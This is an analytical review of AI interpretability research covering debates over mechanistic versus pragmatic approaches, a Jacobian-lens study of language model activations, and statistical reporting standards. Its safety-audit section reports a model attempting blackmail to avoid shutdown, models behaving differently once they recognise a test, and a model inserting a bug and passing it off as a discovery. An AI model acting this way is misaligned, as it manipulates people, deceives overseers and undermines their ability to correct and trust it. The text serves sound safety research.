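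Gao thinks ambitious research can measure its progress too. Every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest measures, so researchers use weaker ones and try to move on to stricter ones. As evidence of progress, he compares circuits for behaviours of about equal complexity. The 2022 circuit for predicting a recipient's name has 26 attention heads of 64 channels each, while circuits from the sparse code models need only half a dozen channels and units. He acknowledges that randomly chosen parts of the sparse models are much harder to understand. His next target is a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, a language model from 2018.

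One reader replied below Gao's essay that no human could hold in mind all the detail a large model has learned from the world. The reader argued that more time for each question wouldn't solve this, because being certain of an answer requires showing that no hidden structure anywhere in the model invalidates it. The reader saw little reason to call Gao's aim ambitious if Gao would settle for answers that are only more reliable. Another reader thought a line of research should count as promising if it could produce results after ten years' work, perhaps with a lot of help from AI.

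Hendrycks and Hiscott argued in May 2025 that mechanistic understanding of large models is probably out of reach. They regard these models as complex systems like the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by tracing molecules. They doubt that a paragraph could explain the behaviour of a model whose weights take up terabytes, because if it could, the model could probably be far smaller. They also worry that a short explanation leaves out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. Finally, they argue that fifteen years of research have produced almost no practical results. For example, sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests.

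The argument about size counts against a short explanation of a whole model, but much less against a short explanation of one behaviour, because most of the weights may serve other purposes. The argument about unusual cases is harder to answer, because a developer who wants to rule out rare misbehaviour can't accept an explanation that is right only on average.

Hendrycks and Hiscott still recommend studying a model's internals through *representation engineering*, which identifies patterns across many units and then strengthens or suppresses them to change behaviour. Williams and colleagues reject Hendrycks and Hiscott's charge that the mechanistic approach is reductionist, since mechanisms exist at many levels. By Woodward's standard, someone who steers a model along a broad direction and observes the result is also investigating causes. The correction of Sonnet 4.5's test results, often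 cited as a success of interpretability, used this kind of method, so it supports representation engineering at least as much as it supports the search for circuits.

All three camps therefore accept interventions but disagree about how much further detail researchers should look for. The pragmatic approach has the better record in ranking models, flagging properties and changing behaviour. Gao's argument is stronger where someone needs a guarantee about unfamiliar inputs or hidden causes, but ambitious research hasn't yet produced such a guarantee for any large model. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a later essay, calls the pragmatic view "quietly broken", while granting that it is hard to persuade people to make a slow bet on understanding when time is short. Nanda, Engels and colleagues themselves warn that researchers can optimise for a proxy task until it no longer tracks the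 goal.

### Words a model could say

In July 2026, Anthropic published a study that combines reading and intervening on a large scale. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calculated how a small change in a layer's activations would change the last layer, at the same token and at every later one. They averaged these effects over 1,000 texts, which gave one matrix J per layer. For any activations h,

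word scores = W · norm(J·h)

where W is the matrix with which the model turns its last layer into a score for each token, and norm is a rescaling step. The words with the highest scores are the ones that such activations tend to make the model say, now or later. Gurnee and colleagues call this the *Jacobian lens*, after the mathematical name for a matrix of slopes.

When Sonnet 4.5 is given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, though the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. This doesn't show how the model uses "spider" here, because J describes average effects over many texts. The researchers then measured how strongly the activations pointed in the directions for "spider" and "ant", and swapped the two values. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swaps like this produced the matching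 new answer in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and 54% for a smaller model, Haiku 4.5.

Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the numbers did, so the model apparently used the animal to work out the number. This makes it less likely that the animal swap worked only because the direction for "spider" partly overlaps with the direction for "8".

In another experiment, the model did four kinds of task with passages in Spanish and other languages. The name of the language appeared in the readings about equally often in all four, but the model relied on it in only two. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French", the model named the wrong language, and it named Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in the passage's language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when a French sentence interrupted it.

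The model can also use a line's length without representing it in a form this lens can read. When it continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens's readings. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked the model how long a line was, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65.

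The directions that the lens finds account for little of the variance in the activations. For unspoken steps like "spider", the researchers found a direction without the lens by averaging over prompts that imply the same thing. About 10% to 15% of that direction's variance lay along the lens's word directions, but swapping that part changed the answer in 61% of 90 cases. Swapping the rest changed the answer in 28% of cases, and in 6% when the researchers kept the strengths of the relevant words fixed. As in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, a feature's share of the variance was a poor guide to its importance.

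Gurnee and colleagues compare these word directions to a *global workspace*, which some neuroscientists think makes a small selection of the brain's contents available to many processes at once. Interventions support the claims that the model can report these contents and reason with them. They give weaker support to the claim that many processes can use the same content. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language and continent to the correct ones for China, but only 76 of 192 swaps involving countries, months, animals and numbers succeeded, or 101 at double strength. The estimate that about 25 words are active at a time comes from readings alone, so it doesn't show that the model uses all 25.

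Most of the experiments used Anthropic's models, which outsiders can't inspect. The method also works on open models, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on one.

### Internal evidence in safety audits

Anthropic's researchers have used the lens in their audits of new models. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant with access to a company's email. The prompt included emails about an executive's affair and an announcement that the same executive planned to shut the assistant down that day. Before the model had written anything, the lens showed "leverage" and "scandal" at the emails about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" at the announcement of the shutdown. It also showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt.

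The researchers tested the second group of words by removing the directions for 28 words and word fragments, such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation". The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%. The model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 altered runs, compared with none of 180 unaltered runs. In the large majority of altered runs, it still refused on ethical grounds. The intervention therefore gives causal evidence that recognising the test helped prevent blackmail, whereas the claim that the model was considering blackmail when the lens showed "leverage" rests on lens readings.

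Several other audit cases rest on readings too. An auditing program gave Claude Opus 4.5 invented search results alleging that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team. The model didn't mention them in its answer, and the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud". Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model omitted the results because it had recognised an attempt to manipulate it. This is plausible, but to test it they would have to remove those words and see whether the model then mentioned the results.

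In its pre-release audit, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in a program, then decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" as the model changed its plan and "fake" as it wrote that it would add the bug. The transcript already proves the deception, but the readings also suggest that the network represented the bug as fake at that moment, which would be evidence against an honest mistake.

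The word "fake" appears in all three cases, but it seems to refer to the whole situation in the first, to the search results in the second and to the model's own work in the third. A list of words doesn't show what each word refers to. This also makes the blackmail result harder to interpret, because removing "fake" may have changed more than the model's recognition of a test.

In these audits, developers use internal evidence to correct a misleading test or to suggest an explanation for behaviour they have seen, but they haven't used it to show that a model has no hidden tendency to misbehave. Gurnee and colleagues say that if a model is practised enough at a misbehaviour, it might not involve the words their lens can read, just as handling line breaks doesn't.

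Anthropic has also tried to use these findings to change behaviour. It trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. The model's behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the readings. Removing the directions for those words eliminated most of the improvement, which is much better evidence than the readings alone that the training worked through those directions.

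### Declaring, measuring and testing a claim

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes that researchers report interpretability findings as statistical results. They should first state the question, the explanations they considered and how they measure error. They should then report how much error the best explanation leaves, whether others fit equally well, and how much the result varies with the data, random seeds and analysis choices. Finally, they should test the result against a *null*, a comparison in which the claimed mechanism is absent.

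In the blackmail experiment, for example, if the runs were independent, 13 attempts in 180 would be compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 12%, and the zero attempts in the unaltered runs with a rate of up to about 1.7%. A model that attempted blackmail once in 1,000 runs would make no attempts in 180 runs 84% of the time. The real uncertainty is larger, because the runs used only six different prompts. A suitable control would be to remove the directions for 28 unrelated words, to check that the damage from removing any 28 directions doesn't cause blackmail.

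Gurnee and colleagues use controls of this kind in other experiments. In one, they planted a concept in the activations and asked the model whether it noticed anything. The model named the concept in 54% of cases. This dropped to 9% after they disabled the attention heads that seemed to pass such concepts between tokens. Disabling the same number of random heads in the same layers didn't reduce it.

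The right null depends on what the result is used for. If a probe finds dangerous requests just as well in a random network, the developer can't claim that training taught the model to recognise danger. But the probe may still work as a monitor, and for that purpose the more useful comparison is with a simple filter that reads only the text of the request. The paper doesn't exempt pragmatic research from its recommendations, because success on a practical task can also be an artefact if nobody has compared it with a null.

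According to the paper, the practice adds little work for methods that researchers apply to a trained network. They can rotate a layer's activations at random or reset one block of layers without training anything, and they can estimate uncertainty by resampling stored activations. Twenty random comparisons are enough for a p-value below 0.05. Researchers don't have to use the paper's notation, as long as they could state their question and the explanations they permit.

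This estimate seems right for probes, but other methods take more work. A sparse autoencoder has to be trained separately on each random network's activations, so twenty comparisons could mean training twenty autoencoders. Looking for rival explanations is harder still, since Méloux and colleagues could search exhaustively only in tiny networks. When people interpret a model's circuits by hand, a fair null would require them to interpret circuits from altered models too, without knowing which are which. That is a lot of work for an early exploration, which the paper exempts, but it is reasonable when a company will use the finding to decide whether to release a model.
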